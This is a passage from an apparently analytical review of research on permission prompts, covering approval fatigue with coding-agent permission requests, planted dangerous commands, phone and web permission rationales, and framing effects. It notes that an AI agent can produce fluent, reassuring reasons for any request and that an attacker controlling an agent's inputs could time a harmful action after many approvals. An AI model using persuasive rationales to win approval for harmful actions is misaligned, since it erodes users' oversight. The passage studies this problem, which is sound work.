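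A second group of students saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, and its refusal rate fell only to 76%. Students in both groups could have become more relaxed because they broke the rule and nothing bad happened, so the gap between the groups suggests that visual sameness accounted for much of the first group's decline. The second group's smaller decline could have come from lost attention, from learning that the apps were harmless, or from both.

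Users may become habituated to an agent's rationales, as they do to fixed purpose strings, because the new text still appears in a familiar box. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), summarised by Vance and colleagues, participants saw a dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and then its message changed. Only 14% noticed immediately. The other 86% would also have missed, at least at first, an honest warning about raw invoice rows if it had appeared there.

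People also get little feedback that would teach them to slow down, because careless approvals rarely cause harm. Prompts interrupt another task, and accepting lets the user return to it at once, while refusing means working out what to do instead. One software practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that careful review defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

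### People approving agent actions

Coding agents combine all of these conditions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers using its coding agent get permission prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. The announcement also reports the largest controlled study so far of how people respond to these prompts.

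A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command had no effect because it existed only as text on the screen.

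Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline within sessions fits the earlier research on habituation, but the low starting point matters more. About 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session, after few prompts. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. Others may have failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about damage to someone else's test environment. The study can't separate these explanations.

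Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the vendor did not randomize when the command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the fastest and least careful ones. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while making automatic review the default for most of its paying users, and poor human performance supported that decision. The overall result is still hard to dismiss. With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the share who did not approve the command by only about two percentage points in either direction. Even if a much more generous test doubled that share, nearly three-quarters of people would still approve the command.

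The study's main limitation for assessing AI-written justifications is that nobody varied the rationale, so it cannot show whether a frank explanation of the danger would have led more testers to refuse, or a reassuring one even fewer. It does show that an explanation in an ordinary prompt would have to overcome a strong tendency to approve.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than these testers. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These answers could overlap, since someone may read one request closely and skim the next. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee remembered being quite concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after the requests started to look alike.

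Many people said that their attention depended on the request. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they behave as they say, they are more likely to pay attention to a rationale for these requests than for routine ones. But a request only seems unexpected to someone who has at least glanced at it, and a reassuring rationale could make it seem expected.

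The survey also asked about the reasoning that an agent may display as it works, and 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped it or read less of it because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. This reasoning is usually much longer than a one-sentence rationale, so the figure can't be applied directly to permission prompts, but it suggests that fewer people may read a fuller explanation.

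These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and online groups about AI agents. The answers also seem inconsistent, since fewer than half said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. As Salerno and colleagues note, the number of people who reported growing less careful is probably an undercount. Someone who has stopped noticing prompts may be unaware of the change.

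*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

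Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. Nearly 65% of them approved it, although the game's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, including an instruction to send data to an outside address. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Wauters concludes that players may not have read the log closely. Some may have read it without understanding the code, and an honest plain-language rationale could have helped them.

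Players also missed more threats towards the end of a game, though Wauters cautions that they may have been rushing to finish before time ran out. The game also differed from real work in that about 34% of its commands were threats and players knew their task was to find them.

That difference may help explain why the results vary so much. The students in the app store and the players of the game knew what to look for, and about a third of what they saw was bad. They caught most of it, at least at first. Anthropic's testers weren't told what to look for, and each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to what a real agent's user would face.

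### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which it takes as a sign that many people are clicking by reflex. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described approval fatigue in similar terms.

A careful reviewer can have the same approval rate as one who reads nothing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which should be refused (all numbers in this example are invented). The careful reviewer refuses those 20 and mistakenly refuses 10 harmless ones, which leaves 970 approvals, or 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average those approvals include more than 19 of the 20 bad requests.

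The reason is easy to see in a formula. If q is the share of requests that deserve refusal, and H and F are the shares of proper and improper requests that a person grants, then:

approval rate = (1 − q)H + qF

With q at 2%, catching every bad request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only two percentage points. A small change in how readily users approve harmless requests can easily hide that. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. Users may have grown less attentive, but the agent may also have started making better requests, or users may have set up rules that changed which requests reached them.

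A planted command avoids this problem because the experimenter knows that people should refuse it. The share of people who approve it directly estimates F, which was 86.4% for Anthropic's testers. The careful reviewer in the example would have an F of zero and the random one an F of 97%, so a planted command would distinguish them even though their approval rates are identical.

Calculating d′ requires H as well as F, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers approved harmless commands. If H stayed at 97%, the figure for real users, then d′ would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24 as F rose from 83% early in a session to 95% after 50 prompts, and the testers would have almost lost the ability to tell harmless commands from harmful ones. But if H rose from 97% to 99.5% over the same period, d′ would not have changed, and the testers would only have become more permissive.

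Either change lets more dangerous commands through, but the remedies differ. Someone who no longer takes in the text needs something to restore their attention, while someone who reads it and approves anyway may need a reason to take the risk seriously. A future study could distinguish the two by also recording the answers to the harmless prompts.

Users don't seem to approve everything by reflex. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often and before the work begins, so reading them interrupts less. They also give people more to disagree with. Someone who sees no danger in a plan may still reject it because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't mean that people are 13 times as attentive to plans. But the rejections do show that many users will read and push back on text written by an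 agent when the decision seems worth their time.

### Whether it is rational not to read

If nearly every request is harmless, approving them without reading may be a sensible use of time. In the best-known version of this argument, the security researcher Cormac Herley held in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes effort every day while the harm it prevents is rare. Akhawe and Felt similarly write that it may be "safe and rational" to click through false certificate warnings.

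Suppose reading a request properly takes ten seconds and one request in 10,000 would do serious harm. A user who reads every request spends 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for each harmful one caught. If the worst likely outcome is losing an afternoon's work, the user would do better to approve everything and occasionally redo the work.

But the same calculation favours reading when the possible loss is a company's production database. A sensible user would vary the effort with the stakes, as most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they did. This requires at least a glance at every request to find the few that need closer reading. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a glance should often have been enough for someone who understood commands, yet 86% of testers approved them. Some testers may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. If so, they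 were being rational in Herley's sense, and their approvals are weak evidence of how they would protect their own files.

The calculation also includes only the user's losses. If the invoice agent sends out raw rows, the suppliers may be harmed most, though they had no part in the decision to save ten seconds. The rate of harmful requests also may not stay at one in 10,000. An attacker who controls what an agent reads could try to delay a harmful action until the user has approved dozens of ordinary ones.

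Even when skipping the rationale is the best policy, it changes what an approval means. A user who considers the risks and decides to let the agent proceed without reading the rationale may have authorised it in Faden and Beauchamp's broad sense, but that consent rests only on general trust in the agent. The record of the click would look the same if the rationale had been false.

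## What reasons did to permission decisions on phones and on the web

People may notice that a request comes with a reason without taking in what the reason says. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) tested requests for six kinds of data, including location, on 772 smartphone users. Some requests had a purpose string, the developer's reason inside the iOS permission dialog, and others had none. People granted requests with a reason more often than requests without one. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, note that this happened regardless of what the reason said.

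If the content of the reasons made no difference, giving reasons made people more permissive without helping them choose what to refuse. That would be true however many of the requests deserved refusal, because reasons can only help people tell requests apart if people respond differently to good and bad reasons. But the difference between two reasons is harder to detect than the difference between some reason and none, so the experiment may have missed modest effects of content.

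### Reasons without content

Psychologists had found something similar at a university copying machine. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment in which someone approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The person asking gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or a placebic one (having to make copies). The placebic reason adds nothing, since everyone at a copying machine has copies to make. These are the shares of people who agreed:

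| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 pages) | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large (20 pages) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For the small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and her colleagues called this mindless behaviour, in which people recognise the pattern of a request followed by "because" and comply without considering the reason given. The empty reason did not make people more likely to agree to the larger favour, presumably because they stopped to think about it.

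The famous result is weaker than its reputation. For the small favour, the group given no reason and the group given the placebic reason had only 15 people each, so the rise from 60% to 93% comes from five more people agreeing. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people agreed less often when the asker's reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they must have been listening to the reason even for a small favour.

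A permission prompt resembles the small favour because answering takes one tap, although the person may be giving away a lot. A placebic effect could therefore explain what Tan and colleagues found. If so, an uninformative sentence should raise approvals about as much as a real explanation. Google researchers tested this directly in a later experiment.

### Decisions on people's own phones

In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded people's real permission decisions, which may differ from their survey answers. They recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements and offered each $10 to keep a monitoring app on their own Android phone for 30 days. The app logged 36,152 permission decisions, of which 16.7% were refusals. It also looked for explanations that other apps displayed just before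 a request.

People refused 7.1% of the requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by grants) were still about half as high with an explanation after the researchers adjusted for country, age, education, privacy attitudes, type of permission and whether the person had expected the request.

However, the explanations were not randomly assigned. A developer who explains a request may also have a better-known app or ask at a more sensible moment. The statistical model accounted for differences in refusal rates between apps, but it could not account for everything that leads a developer to explain one request and not another.

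The refusal rate for explained requests also leaves out many refusals. Some apps explain the request in their own dialog, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the person taps "Not now", the app may never trigger Android's dialog, and the researchers calculated refusal rates only from answers to Android's dialog. They found 540 refusals in the apps' own dialogs but left them out because this affected only 15% of apps. But 15% is also the share of apps that gave any explanation, so the missing refusals belong to the group whose refusal rate looks low.

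The 7.1% refusal rate for explained requests seems to come from 1,804 requests, of which people refused about 128. Adding all 540 missing refusals would raise the rate to about 28%, nearly twice the rate for unexplained requests. That is probably too high, because one person may have tapped "Not now" several times for the same permission, and some of the dialogs came from web pages. But adding about a third of the 540 would erase the difference between explained and unexplained requests. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations reduce refusals.

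Some of the 36,152 requests must have deserved refusal, but nobody identified which. So even if explanations did halve the refusal rate, they might have prevented mistaken refusals, justified refusals or both.

### What people expected

After many of the decisions, Cao and colleagues also asked participants in a short survey whether they had expected the request. Participants had refused 26.9% of the requests they called unexpected, compared with 12.2% of those they had expected. This gap was larger than the one for explanations, and it appeared for all six permission types the researchers compared.

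Participants answered this question after making their decision, so some may have called a request unexpected because they had just refused it. The researchers had a less biased measure from the time of installation, when they asked participants which permissions they thought the new app required. Expectation still mattered by this measure, but much less. People later refused 14.2% of the requests they had not predicted and 10.2% of those they had.

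People can expect a permission request even when it is improper. When installing an app, people often predicted permissions that it never requested, and the researchers suspect that these people had become used to apps asking for more than they need. Someone with that experience might grant a wallpaper app access to their location because they expected it to ask.

Even when people said they had not expected a request, they granted it almost three-quarters of the time. Their most common explanation for refusing a request was that they could always grant it later (27% of refusals). Others did not use the feature in question (25%) or thought the app shouldn't need the permission (23%). A rationale could change the minds of this last group, and perhaps should if the app has a good use for the data.

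### Timing and reasons in a controlled experiment

Elbitar and colleagues avoided the problem of developers choosing when to explain by running an experiment. After collecting the app rationales described earlier, they built interactive imitations of 30 apps. Each had four versions, which asked for permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, with or without a rationale. They recruited 473 people through Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person used four different apps, one for each combination of timing and rationale, in random order.

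Every rationale stated that the app required access to some resource and then gave the purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops or blocking harassing calls. Participants had a goal for each app, such as holding a conference call with colleagues, and then said whether they would grant the permission.

Giving a rationale multiplied the odds of granting a permission by 2.73, and asking at the moment the feature needed the data multiplied them by 1.48. For an average user and app, the grant rate was about 74% with neither, 81% with the timing alone, 89% with the rationale alone, and 92% with both. The researchers report the 74% and the 92%, and the other two figures follow from their odds ratios.

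| | Request at launch | Request when the feature needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 74% | 81% |
| Rationale | 89% | 92% |

The researchers also adapted scales from health psychology, which patients use to evaluate treatment decisions, to permission decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how informed they felt, how satisfied they were with their decision and how much control they felt they had over it. For requests at launch, a rationale raised the average rating for feeling informed by 0.66 points and for satisfaction by 0.18. For requests made when a feature needed the data, it raised the informed rating by only about 0.29 points and did not significantly change satisfaction. It had no significant effect on perceived control at either time.

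When a request was well timed, people could apparently infer some of what a rationale would have told them. Someone who has just tapped a microphone button, for example, can work out why the app is requesting permission to record sound. If rationales raised approvals only by making people feel better informed, they should have had less effect in this situation than at launch, when people had less to go on. But they multiplied the odds of granting permission by about as much in both cases. Some of the increase may therefore have come from something else, such as politeness or the mere presence of a reason.

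The timing result may not apply directly to agents. An agent usually asks for permission partway through a task, but the request may be for a step that the user did not choose and may not have expected. In that respect the request is more like one made at launch, so a rationale adds more.

When the researchers asked participants to recall the rationales, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated to the text. The effects on decisions persisted among participants who recalled at least one rationale, so inattentive participants do not explain the whole result. Only 57% knew that the app developer had written the text, while 37% thought it came from the operating system. Those 37% may have trusted a developer's sales pitch as if it were a notice from Android.

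None of the requests clearly deserved refusal. The researchers chose a reasonable purpose for each app, and participants had a goal that required the permission. The experiment therefore estimates how rationales affect approvals of proper requests only. It cannot show whether rationales help people tell proper requests from improper ones (discrimination, or d′) or just make them more willing to approve.

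Elbitar and colleagues conclude that apps should always give a rationale, because it increases approvals and helps users make informed decisions. Their evidence supports the claim about approvals for mock apps with honest rationales. Their only evidence that rationales help users make informed decisions is that people reported feeling informed.

### Rationales on websites

*Understanding User Consent Choices*, a doctoral dissertation (Elbitar, 2025), combines this experiment with a study of phrasing and another of the web. The web study first appeared separately as *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) and used a much larger source of real behaviour. The researchers searched about 770,000 web pages for text explaining requests for notifications, location, camera or microphone, and found such rationales on roughly 85,000. A few ready-made software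 libraries for notifications supplied most of them.

The researchers had Chrome usage data for about 2,700 pages, some with rationales and some with none detected, showing how often visitors granted, refused, dismissed or ignored the browser's prompt. They used regression to estimate how each feature of a rationale related to these rates, accounting for the type of permission. A rationale in a neutral tone was associated with a grant rate eight percentage points higher than the rate with no detected rationale.

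This result depends heavily on the adjustment. Before it, the median grant rate was 12.5% on pages with a neutral rationale and 15.1% on pages without one. People rarely grant notification requests, which are also the requests that websites most often explain, so a raw comparison makes rationales look worse than they may be. But other differences between websites remain, such as those between the visitors to a video-calling site and the visitors to a shop that wants to send special offers, who have different reasons for being there.

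Including a direct request to allow access in the rationale was associated with a 30-point increase in the grant rate, while explaining the permission's purpose was associated with an increase of only four points. If visitors mainly needed to understand the purpose, the explanation would probably matter more. The direct request may have helped people find the right button, or it may have appeared on sites where they were already trying to use the camera.

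The rationale's size on the screen may have mattered even more, though the researchers had usage data for only 242 websites whose designs they had classified. Overlays, which dim the page and often point an arrow at the browser's prompt, were associated with a 41-point increase when they appeared before or alongside the prompt. Full-screen rationales were associated with a 33-point increase. These designs make people likely to notice the request, but they can also make it difficult to continue without answering.

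When the rationale offered an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location, the grant rate was nine points lower. Visitors who saw these rationales may have been glad of the choice. A website owner who judged a rationale only by its grant rate would count this as a failure, although offering an alternative makes consent more voluntary.

Elbitar and colleagues also matched some of the designs with 443 responses to a Chrome survey. Visitors who saw a rationale dialog before the browser's prompt were more likely to find the request annoying and less likely to find the decision easy, even though such dialogs were associated with higher grant rates. In the mock-app experiment, by contrast, rationales increased satisfaction with requests made at launch.

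The web data have the same gap as the data from Android. A visitor who declines in the website's own dialog may never see the browser's prompt, so Chrome does not record a refusal. The researchers collected the rationales in early 2023 and the usage data in mid-2024, so some pages may have changed in between. They call for a controlled experiment to establish which rationales work. Such an experiment would also need to label the requests, because an approval of useful directions and an approval of unwanted advertising count equally as successes in the Chrome data.

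### An experiment with an unnecessary request

Berke and Johnson, both at Google, asked 2,579 Android users in the United States to imagine opening a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, each of which requested their location. The ride-sharing app needed their exact location, and the news app could manage with their general area. The wallpaper app did not need their location, so many people would have good grounds to refuse its request.

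The researchers randomly varied the reason in the dialog. Participants saw no reason, one the researchers called high-quality, one that mentioned advertising, or the uninformative statement "Your location is needed for app functionality". That statement is close to a placebic reason, so the experiment also tested whether such a reason would raise approvals.

Neither the presence of a reason nor its content had a detectable effect. The table gives the share of people who allowed precise or approximate access. Treating the ride-sharing request as proper and the wallpaper request as improper also gives a rough d′ for each kind of reason.

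| Reason shown | Allowed the wallpaper app | Allowed the ride-sharing app | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 97.9% | 1.80 |
| "High quality" | 56.2% | 97.5% | 1.80 |
| Uninformative | 56.1% | 97.3% | 1.77 |
| Mentions advertising | 57.9% | 97.7% | 1.80 |

People distinguished between the two apps fairly well, and equally well whether or not they saw a reason. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about wallpaper and ride-sharing apps. Their choices between precise and approximate location also suggest this. Among those who allowed access, 91% gave the ride-sharing app their precise location, while 71% gave the news app only their approximate location.

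A wallpaper app that said it would use people's location to improve its advertising and marketing got about as many approvals as one that gave no reason. This is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect users. Some participants may not have minded, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But other people do object to this use of their data, and one would expect at least some of them to refuse once the app told them about it.

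Most participants probably did not take in the reason. After the last request, only 32% could identify the reason they had seen from a list of six options, which included having seen no reason and not knowing. The researchers repeated their analysis for those who could and again found no significant effect, but they could do this only for the ride-sharing app, whose requests nearly everyone allowed whatever the reason. This leaves open whether attentive people would have responded to a frank reason from the wallpaper app.

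The supposedly high-quality reason for the wallpaper app was also poor. It was that the app would use location to improve the service and provide "a better experience", with no explanation of how. A developer whose app has no real need for the data can hardly give a good reason without lying. But the experiment did not test a reason that made the lack of need obvious, such as a statement that the app would work just as well without the location.

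*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) reports what appears to be the same experiment, along with a survey of 323 Android developers. Most of the developers supported requiring apps to give a reason for requesting location. Many expected this to lead more users to grant access, although some worried that apps would give dishonest reasons. The experiment did not support the prediction about access. But people did think better of the platform when apps gave reasons that did not mention advertising, so giving a reason can improve a company's reputation even if it doesn't improve users' decisions.

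### Why the experiments disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two large experiments. For the wallpaper app, the high-quality reason multiplied the estimated odds of granting permission by 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.09. That whole range is far below the 2.73 in the mock-app experiment. It also excludes an effect close to the placebic one that Langer and her colleagues reported for a small favour.

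The rationale's position may explain part of the difference. The mock apps showed it in a separate dialog before Android's permission dialog, whereas the Google researchers put it inside the permission dialog. A separate dialog is harder to overlook, and the large effects of overlays on websites fit this explanation. An AI agent's one-sentence reason inside the approval prompt is closer to Google's design, so users may overlook it.

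The mock apps also gave people more cause to care about the reason. Participants had a goal to achieve and rated the clarity of the permission's purpose before they used each app, which may have drawn their attention to that purpose. They also saw some requests with reasons and some without, so a missing reason could stand out. In Google's experiment, people in the group without reasons had no requests with reasons to compare against.

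The apps also differed. Most people know why a ride-sharing app requests their location, so they learn little from a stated reason. Some of the mock apps used the permission for a feature that was not visible, and people understood the purpose of these requests least. Google's experiment is therefore good evidence that an ordinary reason in an ordinary dialog can fail to affect decisions, but weaker evidence about specific reasons for unfamiliar requests. Agents will make many unfamiliar requests.

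### When more approvals mean better decisions

An increase in approvals can still be good for users. Suppose someone refuses to let a car maintenance app use the phone's storage because they think it will look at their photos. If the app truthfully explains that it needs the storage to save a backup, and the person then agrees, the reason has corrected a false suspicion. If this happened often enough, approvals of proper requests would rise while approvals of improper ones stayed the same, which would raise d′.

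Cao and colleagues favour this interpretation, suggesting that people grant more permissions when context helps them better understand what an app needs. They also found that 296 participants said they cared a great deal about privacy but refused fewer requests than average, and suggest that these people may choose their apps carefully and understand them well. In partial support, participants with high privacy scores predicted apps' requests more accurately than those with low scores. But that comparison included high scorers who refused many requests, so it does not show that better understanding led the 296 to approve more.

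The mock-app experiment gives more direct support. People were more likely to grant a permission if its purpose was already clear to them before they used the app, and rationales made purposes clearer. Since all the purposes were reasonable, some of the extra approvals probably came from people who had been wrongly suspicious. But although participants who granted a request felt better informed than those who refused, they were less satisfied with their decision and felt less in control of it. This fits the account less well, because people whose doubts had been settled by a good explanation would more likely feel satisfied and in control.

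The presence of a reason can be useful information, even to someone who doesn't read it. If careful developers explain their requests more often than careless ones do, a person who trusts explained requests will be right more often than not. That may be why people develop a habit of responding to reasons. The habit stops being useful once every requester can produce a reason without effort. An AI agent can write a fluent, specific sentence for every request it makes, so the presence of a reason no longer helps a person judge whether the request is a good one.

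## How the wording of a reason changes the answer

Even when every request comes with a reason, the requester can influence the answer by how it words that reason. In *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour* (2023), Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues tested this with an imaginary navigation app called Atlasly. In the neutral version of one request, Atlasly only asked for access to the phone's storage. The gain version added, "Accepting this permission will enhance your user experience with the app." The loss version instead added, "Declining this permission will deteriorate your user experience with the app."

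Both added sentences tell the user that the app works better with the permission than without it. If people still respond to them differently, that is a framing effect, a change in a decision caused by the wording rather than the facts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous with choices about money and human lives. One explanation is that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If so, warning people that the app will work worse without the permission should persuade more of them than saying it will work better with it.

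The neutral version doesn't mention any consequence, so it contains less information than the other two. Someone who would have refused the neutral version but accepts the loss version may be reacting to the wording, or to learning that refusing has a downside.

### Gains and losses

In November 2022, 848 people in the United Kingdom imagined installing Atlasly and opening it for the first time. Each saw a single request, for location, storage or the camera, in one of the three versions. These are the shares who accepted:

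| Permission | Loss | Neutral | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Storage | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Camera | 42% | 37% | 32% |

For storage, the 26-point gap between the loss and gain versions is too large to attribute to chance. But neither version differed clearly from the neutral one once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. So the loss wording may have persuaded people, the gain wording may have discouraged them, or both.

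The researchers chose these permissions because an earlier survey had shown that people understood some of a navigation app's requests much better than others. They conclude that framing affects requests that users cannot easily understand. The storage results fit this conclusion. Some participants wrongly believed that the app needed storage to search for a place, and a person with such a vague idea of the request has little to rely on besides the sentence in the dialog.

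The camera results fit less well. People in the earlier survey had been even less certain why a navigation app would want the camera, yet the differences between wordings were not significant. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues suggest that participants at least knew what a camera does and didn't want the app to see their surroundings. That is plausible, but it is a post hoc explanation, and the groups may have been too small to detect a difference. With about 90 people per version, the camera data are compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for the gain wording to a 24-point advantage for the loss wording. For location, 96% accepted the neutral request, so no other wording could have done much better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that framing can matter a lot for a poorly understood request, but weak evidence that it matters only for such requests.

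The gain wording lowered acceptance, though the researchers had expected it to raise it. Participants found the storage request less trustworthy with that wording, which accounted for the lower acceptance in the researchers' analysis. An unexplained offer of a better experience may sound like a sales pitch. However, participants rated trustworthiness after answering the request, so some may have chosen a rating to match their decision. Framing had no detectable effect on how informed people felt, and people who felt informed were no more likely to accept.

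Fewer than 1% of participants mentioned the wording when they explained their decisions. Most people who saw the storage request were apparently unaware of the wording's influence, though it moved the acceptance rate by up to 26 points. In *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices*, Adjerid, Acquisti and Loewenstein likewise report that the framing of choices about privacy settings often influenced people without their knowing it. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's standard, such hidden influence can be manipulative even when every word is true.

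### What developers write

The Atlasly sentences were invented. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) searched thousands of popular Android apps for rationales to find out how developers word their requests. They then hand-sorted a random sample of 720 sentences from the apps' text files and 428 screenshots.

Fifty-eight percent of the sentences named a specific function, such as finding nearby petrol stations. Another 12% gave a vague reason, such as that the app needed the permission to work correctly, and 30% named no function. The screenshots were somewhat more informative, perhaps because one screen can combine several sentences. Among them, 69% named a specific function, 14% were vague and 17% named no function.

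In 79% of the sentences, developers said what the permission would make possible, and in the other 21% they said what users could not do without it. They addressed the user ("please allow"), described the app's needs ("this app needs") or used an impersonal form ("permission is needed"), and many combined these.

Some rationales had optional parts, all of them rare:

| Optional part | Sentences | Screenshots |
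|---|---|---|
| A promise about how the app will or won't use the permission | 2% | 6% |
| A pointer to more information | 1% | 6% |
| A question asking the user to decide | 3% | 6% |
| An alternative, such as typing in a location | 2% | 3% |
| A reminder that the user can change the permission later | 1% | 3% |

Only about one screen in 30 offered an alternative, although this does the most to make consent voluntary.

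### Which wordings made a difference

Elbitar and colleagues combined these parts into 320 rationales. They recruited 960 people from 31 countries and showed each person four rationales, one each for the camera, location, microphone and storage. For each one, participants imagined that they had just installed a new app. They allowed or denied access, then rated how informed, satisfied and in control they felt on 1-to-7 scales like those in the mock-app experiment.

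The table shows the differences that were statistically significant. A dash means that the researchers found no clear effect.

| Change in wording | Odds of granting | Informed | Satisfied | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a promise about data | × 1.43 | +0.24 | – | +0.17 |
| Adding a reminder that the user can change permissions | × 1.28 | – | – | +0.13 |
| Adding a mention of the privacy policy | – | +0.11 | – | – |
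| Naming a specific function instead of a vague one | – | +0.16 | +0.07 | – |
| Describing a gain instead of a loss | – | – | −0.09 | – |
| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | × 0.71 | – | – | – |

The plainest rationale was only that the app could not work correctly without the permission. The researchers' model implies that an average participant would grant about 64% of such requests. Adding the promise would raise this to about 72%, and adding the reminder would raise it to about 69%. Changing the wording to "We would like" would lower it to about 56%.

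Wording had little influence overall, adding only about one percentage point to the share of the variation in decisions that the model could explain. The researchers tested nine differences in wording against four outcomes, and among 36 comparisons one or two will usually look significant by chance. The results for the promise and the effect of a specific function on feeling informed are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for the privacy policy only just reached significance.

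Naming a specific function made people feel better informed without clearly changing how often they agreed. This fits the earlier experiments in which the content of a reason made little difference to approvals. The information may also have helped some people agree and others refuse, but the experiment can't show this because it included no improper requests. Elbitar and colleagues note that they may have missed a small effect.

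They suspect that "We would like" lowered approvals because politeness makes a permission sound optional. If so, the polite version gave people a more accurate picture, because they were free to refuse. But it was compared with the impersonal "permission is needed", which also doesn't mention the company. The blunter "We need" seemed to lower the odds of approval too, by about a fifth, although that result was not statistically significant. Much of the difference may therefore come from mentioning the company.

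Loss wording did not increase approvals here, although it seemed to for Atlasly's storage request. It did leave people slightly more satisfied with their decisions, so Elbitar and colleagues advise developers to name a specific function and tell users what they will lose without the permission. According to Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board condemns a related practice in its 2023 guidelines, "emotional steering", which includes wording that makes people feel anxious or guilty.

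Both positions are reasonable, because telling users what they lose by refusing can inform them or pressure them. Users told that they can't scan documents without the camera can see that this is true and weigh it in their decision. A warning that their "user experience" will deteriorate is too vague to weigh, so it can work only by making refusal feel risky.

### A promise nobody could check

The most effective addition was the promise "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone." It increased approvals and made people feel more informed than any other wording in the experiment, including an explanation of what the permission was for.

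The promise would be useful information if it were true. In the Atlasly experiment, 5% of participants wrote, unprompted, that they wanted to know what would happen to their data. But Elbitar and colleagues' participants rated the promise as information without any way to check it. The app existed only as pictures of a phone screen, so they could not run it, watch what it sent or read its privacy policy.

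Some participants could have noticed a problem by comparing the promise with the rest of the message. The researchers combined the parts of each rationale at random, so some requests for the microphone included both the purpose of sending voice messages to contacts and a promise that no personal data would leave the phone. Sending a voice message requires sending data off the phone. Requests for storage to attach photos to posts had the same flaw. The study's design paired about a quarter of the promises with a purpose that contradicted them. The researchers don't report whether people believed these promises less. That comparison would help show whether people consider what a promise means or merely notice that the developer has made one.

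The promise is not much easier to check on a real phone. A user could read the privacy policy or the data safety information in Google's app store, but the developer supplies both. Elbitar and colleagues think participants may have taken the promise as a sign of openness, or wrongly assumed that app stores filter out fraudulent requests. They want developers to make such a promise only if they keep it and back it with a legally binding policy, and they want app stores to verify it.

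Verification matters because honest and dishonest developers can write the same sentence. In the invented example from earlier, people shown no reason grant 80% of proper requests and 40% of improper ones. If every request comes with a promise that multiplies the odds of approval by 1.43 for both kinds, people will grant about 85% of the proper requests and 49% of the improper ones. They become more permissive (c falls from −0.29 to −0.51) but no better at telling the requests apart (d′ goes from 1.09 to 1.07). The promise could improve their choices only if dishonest developers made it less often, for instance because they expected an app store to catch them.

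A true statement that people can check may have a similar effect. Phone users can change permissions in the settings, and reminding them of this increased approvals. Brandimarte (2012) describes how people judge risks as less severe when they feel in control, and so feel safer driving than flying. But Elbitar and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely go back to change a permission. Changing it also doesn't retrieve data the app has already sent. When an agent asks to email a file, an assurance that the user can reverse the decision later would usually be false.

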